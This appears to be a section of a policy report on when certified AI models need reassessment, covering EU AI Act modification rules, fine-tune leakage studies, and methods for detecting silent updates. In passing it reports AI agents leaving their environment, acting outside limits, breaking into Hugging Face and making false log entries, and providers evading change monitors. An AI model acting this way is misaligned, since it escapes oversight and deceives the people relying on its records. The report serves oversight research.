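| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Moderate for most users, possibly serious for vulnerable ones | Many users saw it | Wide range of conversations | OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it, but no launch test covered it | Yes, including the tests used to approve updates |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | High, with a real victim | About 700 agents took part | Two models, under unusual test conditions | The tests assumed that agents were isolated | Yes, at once, for every setting that relies on the same isolation |
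| AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High if it happened outside a simulation | 29.2 per cent of runs | Hard security tasks, mostly with unclear limits | It conflicts with the finding that the model respects its limits better than its predecessor | Yes, for propensity and cyber safeguards |

AISI's result is the most borderline of the three. A critic could reasonably object that the filters were off, the scenarios were provocative and the model may have known they weren't real. These objections would be good reasons to keep the certificate in force during the reassessment, but they don't justify skipping it. OpenAI could also test them by running the same scenarios with the filters on and with clearer instructions. AISI used a similar standard after an incident in its own cyber tests in 2026. It could not yet fully explain the agents' behaviour, but judged that the behaviour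 was "possible, sustained, and new" and that this alone deserved attention.

Any such list is weak because the developer usually applies it first, and can describe an awkward event as minor, narrow or impossible to repeat. On its own, the note that an agent left in May would probably have counted as an ordinary fault, and the first unauthorised internet connection two weeks later might have too. A developer should therefore record the surprises it dismisses, with its reasons, and let the examiner read that record. Someone who saw both entries together would have had good reason to ask what the agents were doing before any of them reached Hugging Face.

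## Which changes to a model or its surroundings are material?

The EU AI Act's fullest test for material change applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 3(23), a change to such a system after it is on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned for the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The recital's examples include a change of operating system.

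Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. A change in such a system's performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels regulation think tank, traces the test for material changes to older EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on that law, a manufacturer can keep test results for aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. So even a full new assessment can reuse some old evidence.

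CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later feeds it performance reviews, adds video analysis and uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. These changes are probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The answer is less clear if the retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist with a setting that the vendor supplies. Lowering the cut-off changes who reaches the shortlist without changing the code or the training data.

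The word "foreseen" also gives providers an incentive to describe future changes broadly, because the more changes the first assessment covers, the fewer need reassessment later. An examiner should ask for evidence about each planned change rather than accept a list of possible changes.

The test will also decide whether the Act applies to many older systems. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and systems already in service by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Operators of these systems will therefore have a reason to call their updates minor.

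### Models without a single purpose

This test is a poor fit for general-purpose models. Such models have no "intended purpose", so nobody can tell whether it has changed, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The other half of the test is whether a change affects compliance, which doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether the modified model is a new one with compliance duties of its own.

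CERRE adds that systems built on these models usually have no first conformity assessment as a reference point. For example, a company might license a chatbot for all its employees. Staff in the personnel department first use it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates systematically. The system may have come into high-risk use without anyone modifying it or deciding to deploy it there. The same could happen with an agent that has access to the company's files, with even less human involvement.

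A certified baseline avoids part of this problem, because an examiner can compare a change with the baseline without defining a single purpose.

### The one-third compute rule

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties. The company becomes one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

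Suppose a developer trained a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. A common approximation allows six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The threshold for a downstream firm is a third of the original training compute, or 8 × 10^24 operations. A hospital group that fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens of medical notes uses 1.2 × 10^20 operations, one part in 200,000 of the original training compute. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

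If a firm doesn't know how much compute the original training used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Oddly, this means that whether a firm becomes a provider can depend on what it knows about the original training. In the example, a firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations would become a provider if it knew nothing about that training, because its threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24, but a better-informed firm that used the same amount would not.

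A new provider normally has duties only for its modification, for example to document the additional training data. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a firm whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The rule appears unchanged. CERRE still cited the 2025 guidelines in June 2026, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, above the one-third threshold. Some uncertainty remains because Mayer Brown refers to Commission guidelines on general-purpose models issued in 2026, gives two different dates for them and doesn't mention the one-third rule. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* also describes a Commission FAQ in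 which obligations depend on both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system. A firm near the threshold should check the current text.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that the compute threshold applies only to downstream companies, not the original developer. Under the guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and everything the original developer later does to it counts as part of the same model. The developer in the example could use another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning without legally creating a new model.

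The developer must still assess the risks of a systemic-risk model after such an update. If later training takes a smaller model's total training compute above 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. But the legal meaning of "the same model" is too broad to serve as a certified baseline, because it includes versions that no examiner has tested.

### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

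The one-third rule assumes that the amount of computation roughly indicates how much a model has changed. Experiments by Usama and Qadir (2026) in *Where Did the Update Go?* give strong reasons to doubt this. They trained models for narrow purposes and counted how many answers changed on questions outside the intended subject. Their main test used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The table shows the results for two small open models after fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights.

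| Update | Intended scope | Answers changed outside the scope, Qwen2.5-7B | Answers changed outside the scope, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 medical exam questions | Medicine | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| 2,000 legal questions | Law | 9.5% | 15.6% |
| 2,000 articles teaching the model to file science news under business | News topics | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| 400 deliberately altered facts | Those facts | 98.1% | 81.3% |
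| No update, same questions processed in different batches | None | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The medical update used only a few thousand short texts, a tiny fraction of the original training data, yet it changed one in ten of Qwen's answers on other subjects. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably have missed this, because overall accuracy outside the scope of the medical and legal updates moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though 7 to 13 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong.

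The effect can also vary widely for the same compute. When Usama and Qadir taught Qwen the news rule by adjusting all its weights, the share of outside answers that changed rose from 15.4 to 38.3 per cent as they increased the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Part of the damage in the LoRA version arose because the answer options always came in the same order, and the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options reduced the share of changed answers from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent.

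The average shift in a model's answer probabilities on outside questions tracked changes in its answers much better than compute did. Across 256 trained variants, this shift had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of changed answers. A developer can calculate it without knowing the right answers, but needs both versions of the model and access to their probabilities.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Compute may therefore be a tolerable guide to whether a modification could have created a major new capability, but it is a poor guide to whether the modification has weakened the model's refusals or caused emergent misalignment, because a small fine-tune can do either.

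### Comparing behaviour directly

The JRC study proposes measuring the change in behaviour itself. One method gives the original and modified models a score on each of several broad capabilities and calculates the distance between the two profiles. If the original scores are a_1 to a_n and the modified scores are b_1 to b_n, two possible distances are

L1 = |a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|

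L∞ = the largest single |a_i − b_i|.

L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all capability scores, while L∞ is the size of the largest change. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every capability into account and because, when successive updates move each score in a consistent direction, the distances for each update add up exactly to the total distance. They don't propose a threshold, which they regard as a policy choice.

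The other method compares the models answer by answer, using a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement. Its formula is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds the products, and it then averages the result over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If p_1 and p_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options,

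c_exp = p_1·p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)/(k − 1).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose both versions of a model answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, always with complete certainty, and give the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions. Then c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. The modified model answers one question in five differently, even though its accuracy is the same and its capability profile may be unchanged.

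A model that spreads probability across several answers has a similarity score below 1 even against an identical copy of itself. Examiners should calculate that score first and measure any change from it.

The study favours capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is legally new, because they capture broad change and depend less on the choice of benchmark. This breadth is a weakness for a certificate. Suppose one score in the profile is the percentage correct on 500 questions, five of which concern attacks on industrial control systems. If the coding agent goes from failing all five to passing all five, the score rises by one point. Both distances register a change of 1, which an examiner would probably dismiss as routine. L∞ doesn't help because the dangerous skill is only a small part of a broad category.

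The JRC paper acknowledges that profiles are unsuitable for detecting improvement on a few specific tasks. It suggests adding propensities to the profile but leaves this to future work. For now, an examiner should use a general profile only alongside separate tests for each danger that the certificate rules out.

### Small updates that add up

Several updates can together exceed a limit that none of them breaks alone. In an invented example, the rules allow an L1 distance of up to 4 for each update and up to 10 from the certified baseline.

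| Version | Scores on four capabilities | L1 from previous version | L1 from certified baseline | L∞ from certified baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified baseline | 60, 55, 50, 40 | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 62, 55, 51, 40 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Update 2 | 62, 56, 51, 42 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Update 3 | 63, 56, 53, 42 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Update 4 | 63, 56, 53, 45 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

Every update stays within the limit of 4 for a single update, but the fourth takes the model past the limit of 10 for total change from the baseline. More generally, if each update may move the profile by up to c, n updates can move it by up to n·c. A change that a later update reverses doesn't count against the developer, because the model has moved back towards the baseline.

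This can happen with real models. After Usama and Qadir applied their medical, legal, news and factual updates to Qwen one after another, 19 per cent of its decisions outside all four intended scopes differed from the original model's.

CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns about the extra work. Comparing every update with the certified baseline would catch the problem sooner. This should add little work, since the examiner can save the baseline's scores and answers and test only the new version. The tests will need replacing from time to time, and the examiner will then have to run the new ones on the baseline too.

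### Common changes and the premises they affect

The table connects each of six common technical changes to the reasons for certification, which is more useful than only listing the changes.

| Change | Premise to check first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Safeguards | Lower precision usually costs some capability, but trained refusals are also stored in the weights and may weaken |
| New system prompt | Propensity | Standing instructions steer the model's behaviour in every conversation, and can also draw out skills that earlier tests missed |
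| New tool | Capability | The model can act on systems that were previously out of its reach, and existing filters may not screen those actions |
| Removed filter | Safeguards | More harmful requests reach the same model, and more of its harmful answers reach users |
| Further reinforcement learning | Capability and propensity | Rewards teach new skills and new habits, and may wear away refusals |
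| Longer reasoning | Capability | The same weights can solve harder problems |

Four of the six changes do not alter the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues class better prompts, tools and methods of sampling answers as changes to the system, not the model, which is reasonable when the question is whether a new model exists. But a certificate for a deployed product has to cover these changes too. CERRE therefore wants official guidance to list changes to the model, the system and its safeguards, as well as organisational changes such as a new arrangement for human oversight.

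A developer might lengthen the coding agent's reasoning in March and remove its filter on hacking requests in May. Because the premises depend on one another, the developer should assess the two changes together in May, even if each looked harmless on its own.

Changes in neighbouring systems can also be material. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on a larger population, which makes it more accurate but changes what its scores mean. The second system may then raise fewer of the alarms it should, although nobody has modified it. A certificate for the second system should name, as part of its baseline, the systems that supply its inputs.

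At the other extreme, the JRC study lists changes that can't alter behaviour, such as a new storage format, or new chips and faster calculations that give identical results. The condition about identical results is important because Usama and Qadir found that merely processing questions in different batches changed up to 1 per cent of multiple-choice answers and the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of replies in open-ended chat. Examiners need to measure this background variation before they attribute any difference to an update.

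### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can avoid repeated assessments by approving some changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new submission. Article 43(4) of the AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning.

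Both approaches need evidence that an update changed only what the developer said it would. Usama and Qadir propose "declared change envelopes" to provide it. Before training, the developer defines the set of inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions, for example medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the definition so that nobody can change it later. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same user queries. Any decision that differs on an input outside the envelope counts as leakage. A certificate states that the leakage rate is below a limit, such as 5 per cent. The chance of certifying a model that exceeds the limit is at most 5 per cent.

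This avoids penalising an update for doing its job. If a share m of queries falls inside the envelope, and decisions change at rate r inside it and λ outside it, the overall rate of change is

m·r + (1 − m)·λ.

For the news rule on Qwen, m was 8.9 per cent and r was 23.7 per cent, so 2.1 per cent of all decisions would have changed even with no leakage. The update would therefore have failed a 2 per cent limit on overall change because of its intended effect alone.

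The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, and it can be short. By the rule of three, about 150 queries with no leakage can rule out a leakage rate of 2 per cent. Usama and Qadir's two proposed tests need 172 and 451 queries in this case. The extra queries let the developer check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. With checks every five queries, an ordinary test wrongly certified 33 per cent of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

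None of the plain LoRA updates earned a certificate, even at a 5 per cent limit. The developers also tried "anchoring" the training by adding a penalty whenever the new model's answer probabilities moved away from the old model's on a sample of ordinary questions. This cut leakage from the news rule from 21.8 to 1.6 per cent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 2.7 per cent on Llama, and kept the intended change intact. Anchored versions of the medical, legal and news updates all met the 5 per cent limit on both models, after 200 to 1,750 queries each. They passed again on questions that the researchers had held back until the end.

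Anchoring reduced Qwen's small gain in medical accuracy. It also didn't work on a third model, Mistral-7B, no version of which reliably earned a certificate.

For safety certification, the limits of the method are more serious:

- It covers multiple-choice answers and similar decisions. No update earned a certificate for open-ended chat, where the background variation alone was too large, and the study did not test agents that use tools over many steps.
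- Anchors protect only the kind of output they resemble. After mathematical training of a small Qwen model, multiple-choice anchors left 29.4 per cent of unrelated written answers changed in substance, compared with 36.3 per cent without anchoring. Adding written anchors reduced this to 12.3 per cent.
- An average can hide a disaster. If one query in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, an update could reverse the model's response to every such query and add only 0.01 percentage points to its leakage.

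A fairly simple remedy for the last problem is to set separate, much stricter limits for dangerous requests and to test them on purpose-built questions. Such limits would need many more test questions than a 5 per cent limit does.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding the effects of fine-tuning in advance, and they doubt that one will appear soon, because nobody can tell how a network will adapt to new data before it is trained on them. The envelope experiments partly confirm this. How well a question matched the description of an update barely helped to predict whether the answer would change. A cheap pilot run of the training predicted the changes far better, but even then a developer would have had to declare 19 to 40 per cent of all queries in advance to keep leakage below 5 per cent.

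The two positions are compatible because an envelope commits the developer to a limit rather than predicting what an update will do. The evidence that an update stays within that limit comes from testing the finished model. Regulators could therefore approve the test, the limits and the permitted kinds of change in advance, while requiring every update to pass the test before release. Approving future fine-tuning based on a description alone would require the kind of prediction that the JRC paper considers impossible for now.

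### Legal certainty for downstream firms

The strongest argument for the one-third rule is that a firm can apply it before spending any money. The hospital group in the earlier example can work out its compute in a few minutes. Under a behavioural test, it would have to finish training and benchmark two models, perhaps without access to the answer probabilities, before it learned whether it had become a provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that such tests may be moderately burdensome. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many businesses in the EU don't develop their own general-purpose models, and these firms most need a clear answer.

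CERRE also values predictability highly. It mainly recommends guidance that combines general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. The EU's guidance on medical software already includes such lists and a flowchart. In draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, the assessment depends on whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely. CERRE wants examples that engineers as well as lawyers can use, and thinks routine updates should normally stay outside the regime so that firms aren't afraid to improve their products.

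Its other recommendations address questions the test leaves open, including when a wider use within the same high-risk field becomes a new purpose and when a general-purpose agent enters such a field. CERRE also asks when testing a new version on some users of a live service stops being research. The report series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial". CERRE says its authors worked independently, and its proposal for a check on cumulative changes would not obviously suit those companies.

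Legal certainty is a good reason to keep a simple compute rule for deciding who owes a provider's duties, but a weak reason to use the same rule for certificates. The hospital group's fine-tune is far below the threshold, so the group does not become a model provider or take on a provider's duties. The fine-tune could still weaken the refusals on which the original certificate relied, and the group would then have no valid certificate.

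A certificate could give downstream firms the certainty they want by listing the changes it allows. For the coding agent, it might allow customers to edit the system prompt within stated limits and connect tools that can only read data. It could require a short set of tests after any fine-tuning, and lapse if a customer removes the filter or gives the agent a tool that can alter other systems. The developer would also need to know about such changes. CERRE notes that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the certificate would have to require it.

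## How can outsiders tell that a certified model has changed?

A certificate can require a developer to report every change, but this helps little if nobody outside the company can check that the developer complies. An unreported change that outsiders can't detect goes unexamined until the next scheduled review, even if it should have triggered a reassessment. At that review, examiners who test only the model being served that day can't tell how long it has differed from the one they certified.

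Developers sometimes miss changes to their own systems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. In the same year, the Grok chatbot on X ran three times with a system prompt that rogue employees or a bad update had altered.

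### Silent updates and the chain of custody

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour towards users and is not publicly disclosed. Disclosure has to link the change to a named version and a date. An unannounced change to a filter is a silent update even if the weights stay the same. Replacing the whole model does not count as one if the company documents the replacement.

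The chain of custody is the record that links the version examiners tested to the version people use. The term comes from criminal evidence, where such a record lets a court check that the item in the courtroom is the one collected at the scene. For a model, the record has to connect the name shown with an answer, the exact version in the safety report and the usage policy that governed that version.

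Model names cause much of the difficulty. Companies sell hosted models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Each request names either a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or an alias, which the company can redirect to a newer version at any time.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months it used that name for ten documented releases. A certificate for "deepseek-chat" would soon have described a model no longer served under that name, while customers' programs kept running without any change to their code. A careful customer could have followed the releases because DeepSeek listed them in its public notes, but customers of a company that keeps no such list could not.

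### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall drew up 29 questions for their Silent Updates Scorecard and answered them for nine model providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. They used the public record to answer four further questions about seven hosting firms, which run other companies' models. The providers scored a mean of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

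| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot name that customers can fix | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider link a served answer to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
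| Ties its usage policy to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but these are hard to connect to a product. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't identify which of them produced the scores.

Anthropic is the only provider that identifies the evaluated version, and it does so only partly. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest result is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but it means that a later examiner who repeats the evaluation on the released model can't treat a different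 result as evidence that the model has changed.

The same model name can cover different products on different platforms. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Together AI and Groq both host OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the model. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which model snapshot the chatbot uses. A certificate therefore has to name the host and the product as well as the model.

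The Scorecard's main limit is that it measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they change a model without saying so. The researchers could use only public evidence, and a company with excellent internal records would score badly if it kept them private. Meta's API was also partly closed during the study. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but didn't score the companies independently. The researchers did search for counterexamples on every question where all providers scored zero, which makes those zeros more reliable.

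### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers.

| Trigger | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a review of the system's legal classification |
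| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts while the model's name stays the same | An update to the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, tools, routing between models, reasoning budget or similar parts | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

Regulators would set the thresholds. The component trigger is probably the easiest to apply, because a developer knows when it has edited a filter and doesn't need to measure anything. Only the developer can see such a change directly, but outsiders can measure drift, so the two triggers are more useful together. For example, if an outside monitor finds a lasting shift in the model's answers and the developer's log has no entry for that week, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

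Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may tune their models to the test set. A provider that knows the test prompts can keep the model's answers to them steady while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, by rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

Rotating prompts is harder in practice because testers must also run each new prompt on the certified baseline, which the developer may have withdrawn from sale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators need continued access to a model after newer versions supersede it, because otherwise nobody can independently repeat a result. A certificate could require this access for as long as it remains in force.

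### Detecting a change from the answers

An outsider can test for a change without the developer's help by sending the same prompts at two different times and checking whether the two sets of answers plausibly come from the same model. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with ordinary text and suggests that customers share their samples through community-run observatories. For open-weight models, an examiner can instead compare the hosted service with the published weights, as *Model Equality Testing* (2024) did for nine commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models.

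Comparing whole answers takes many requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that reveal log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each candidate for the next token. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers average several samples from each period. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i before and after, and there are n tokens, the test statistic is

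S = (|a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

They then shuffle the samples between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. If the original S is larger than almost all the recalculated values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In tests on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, though it was less reliable on small LoRA updates. Its overall AUC was 0.915, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Detecting changes with a benchmark of algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer answers scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, against $332 and $146 for the other two methods.

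Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which nobody has confirmed. All but three affected open-weight models, but the sample leaned towards those models, with only 33 services coming from OpenAI and xAI. They found no change in OpenAI's 19 services. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

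Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. A later study by Chauvin and colleagues does without them by using "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the reply. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, a model nearly always gives the same first token to a prompt, but on a border input it switches between the tied tokens. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of those tokens.

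False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose two tokens tie and each appears half the time. An unchanged model will still give the same token three times in a row with probability

2 × (1/2)^3 = 1/4.

If a monitor uses five such prompts, the chance that all five look broken by accident is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three samples each. They checked 53 live services once a day for 23 days, or about 1,200 checks, so by this rough calculation one false alarm would be unsurprising. They therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

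They found eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them, showing that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real replacement, but weaker evidence about the other seven, which the researchers had not directly confirmed. At the prices of the services they watched, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

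A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but not why. New chips or server software can alter them just as new weights can, and a change to the weights as small as one step of fine-tuning is rarely material. These tests are best used as a quick first check. If the result is positive, an examiner can run the slower comparisons of capability profiles or individual answers.

A result that shows no change is less informative for a certificate. If the developer of the coding agent removed its filter on hacking requests, the reply to the letter "x" would probably stay the same, because the filter doesn't block that prompt. To detect the removal, an examiner would have to include prompts that the filter is supposed to block. The test also compares the model only with the first sample, which examiners can't link to the version they certified unless they took it during the assessment.

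*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that users have no general software method that works reliably against a determined provider.

Hidden reasoning can also prevent monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't monitor two models on Amazon's Bedrock service because the API hid the reasoning that comes before the answer, including the first token. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret test material and check the reasoning summaries that users can see. The auditor would have to prepare before deployment, which fits certification well enough.

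### Hashes, sealed hardware and proofs

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. Replicate, a hosting firm, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they studied, and take Replicate's practice as proof that a commercial service can offer fixed versions.

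An examiner who has the model file can use a hash to prove that it is identical to the one they tested, but they still have to trust the host to run that file when answering requests. If the developer calculates the hash from the weights alone, the system prompt and filters can change without altering it. For a closed model, the examiner could calculate the hash on the developer's premises and publish it in the certificate without revealing the weights.

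Special hardware can reduce the trust that outsiders still need. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of the code and data it has loaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this as the strongest protection against secret model substitution. The method requires software that outsiders can inspect and a known hash of the weights, so the developer has to cooperate. Buyers also have to trust the chip maker.

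Another approach is to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such proofs have been too slow for routine use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) check only a small share of requests, and report that this lowers throughput by less than 1 per cent.

Random checks can detect substituted models even if the checks are rare. If an auditor checks one request in 1,000 and every check detects a substitution, a provider that uses the wrong model for 5,000 requests has about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.999^5000) of escaping detection. If it does so for only 100 requests, the chance is about 90 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at catching systematic cost-cutting but could easily miss a brief change, such as a bad update that the developer reverses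 within minutes.

These techniques establish that a model is the same one that was certified, not that it is safe. People can therefore keep relying on the old evidence until one of the other triggers occurs.

### Continuous assessment under ETSI TS 104 008

In January 2026, ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), a method for checking a system's conformity continuously instead of once a year. An organisation using the method starts with a list of the requirements that apply to one system and turns them into measurements with thresholds that software can check. The software then collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. After a failure, the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

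Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that an audit cycle can start on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update, a data shift or a performance anomaly. The provider can review the results itself, share them with outside auditors, or send them to a certification body that judges conformity on current data.

The coding agent's developer might require that the agent act outside its permitted systems in no more than 1 in 10,000 monitored jobs. Each new version would start a cycle, and a higher rate would change the agent's status within hours or days. The wait for an examination could then be very short for faults that someone has thought to measure.

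A positive status shows that the latest measurements met the thresholds, but not that they were the right measurements. The provider normally chooses them, runs the infrastructure and carries out the cycles. Outsiders have to trust that the logs are complete, which is harder after OpenAI's agents made false entries in July. ETSI's two worked examples are a support assistant that must not leak personal data and a system that forecasts demand. Software can count the faults in both fairly easily, but it can't measure an unfamiliar dangerous skill as easily.

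ETSI presents this method as a way to meet the AI Act's aims, though the Act doesn't require it. ETSI also expects future standards to require continuous assessment. Certification bodies could adopt the method sooner if they choose some of the measurements themselves and receive the raw records directly. They could also test the live service themselves from outside, which would reveal a version the provider had left out of its cycles.

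### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outside testers need permission as well as statistical methods. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms forbid access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although the company has the highest percentage score on the Scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, and a company could plausibly apply such a clause to benchmarking. Together AI, whose change log confirmed the Mistral replacement, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

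The count of six depends on a strict reading, since most academic tests don't help anyone build a rival product. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. The uncertainty may still discourage researchers who can't risk a legal dispute or losing their account.

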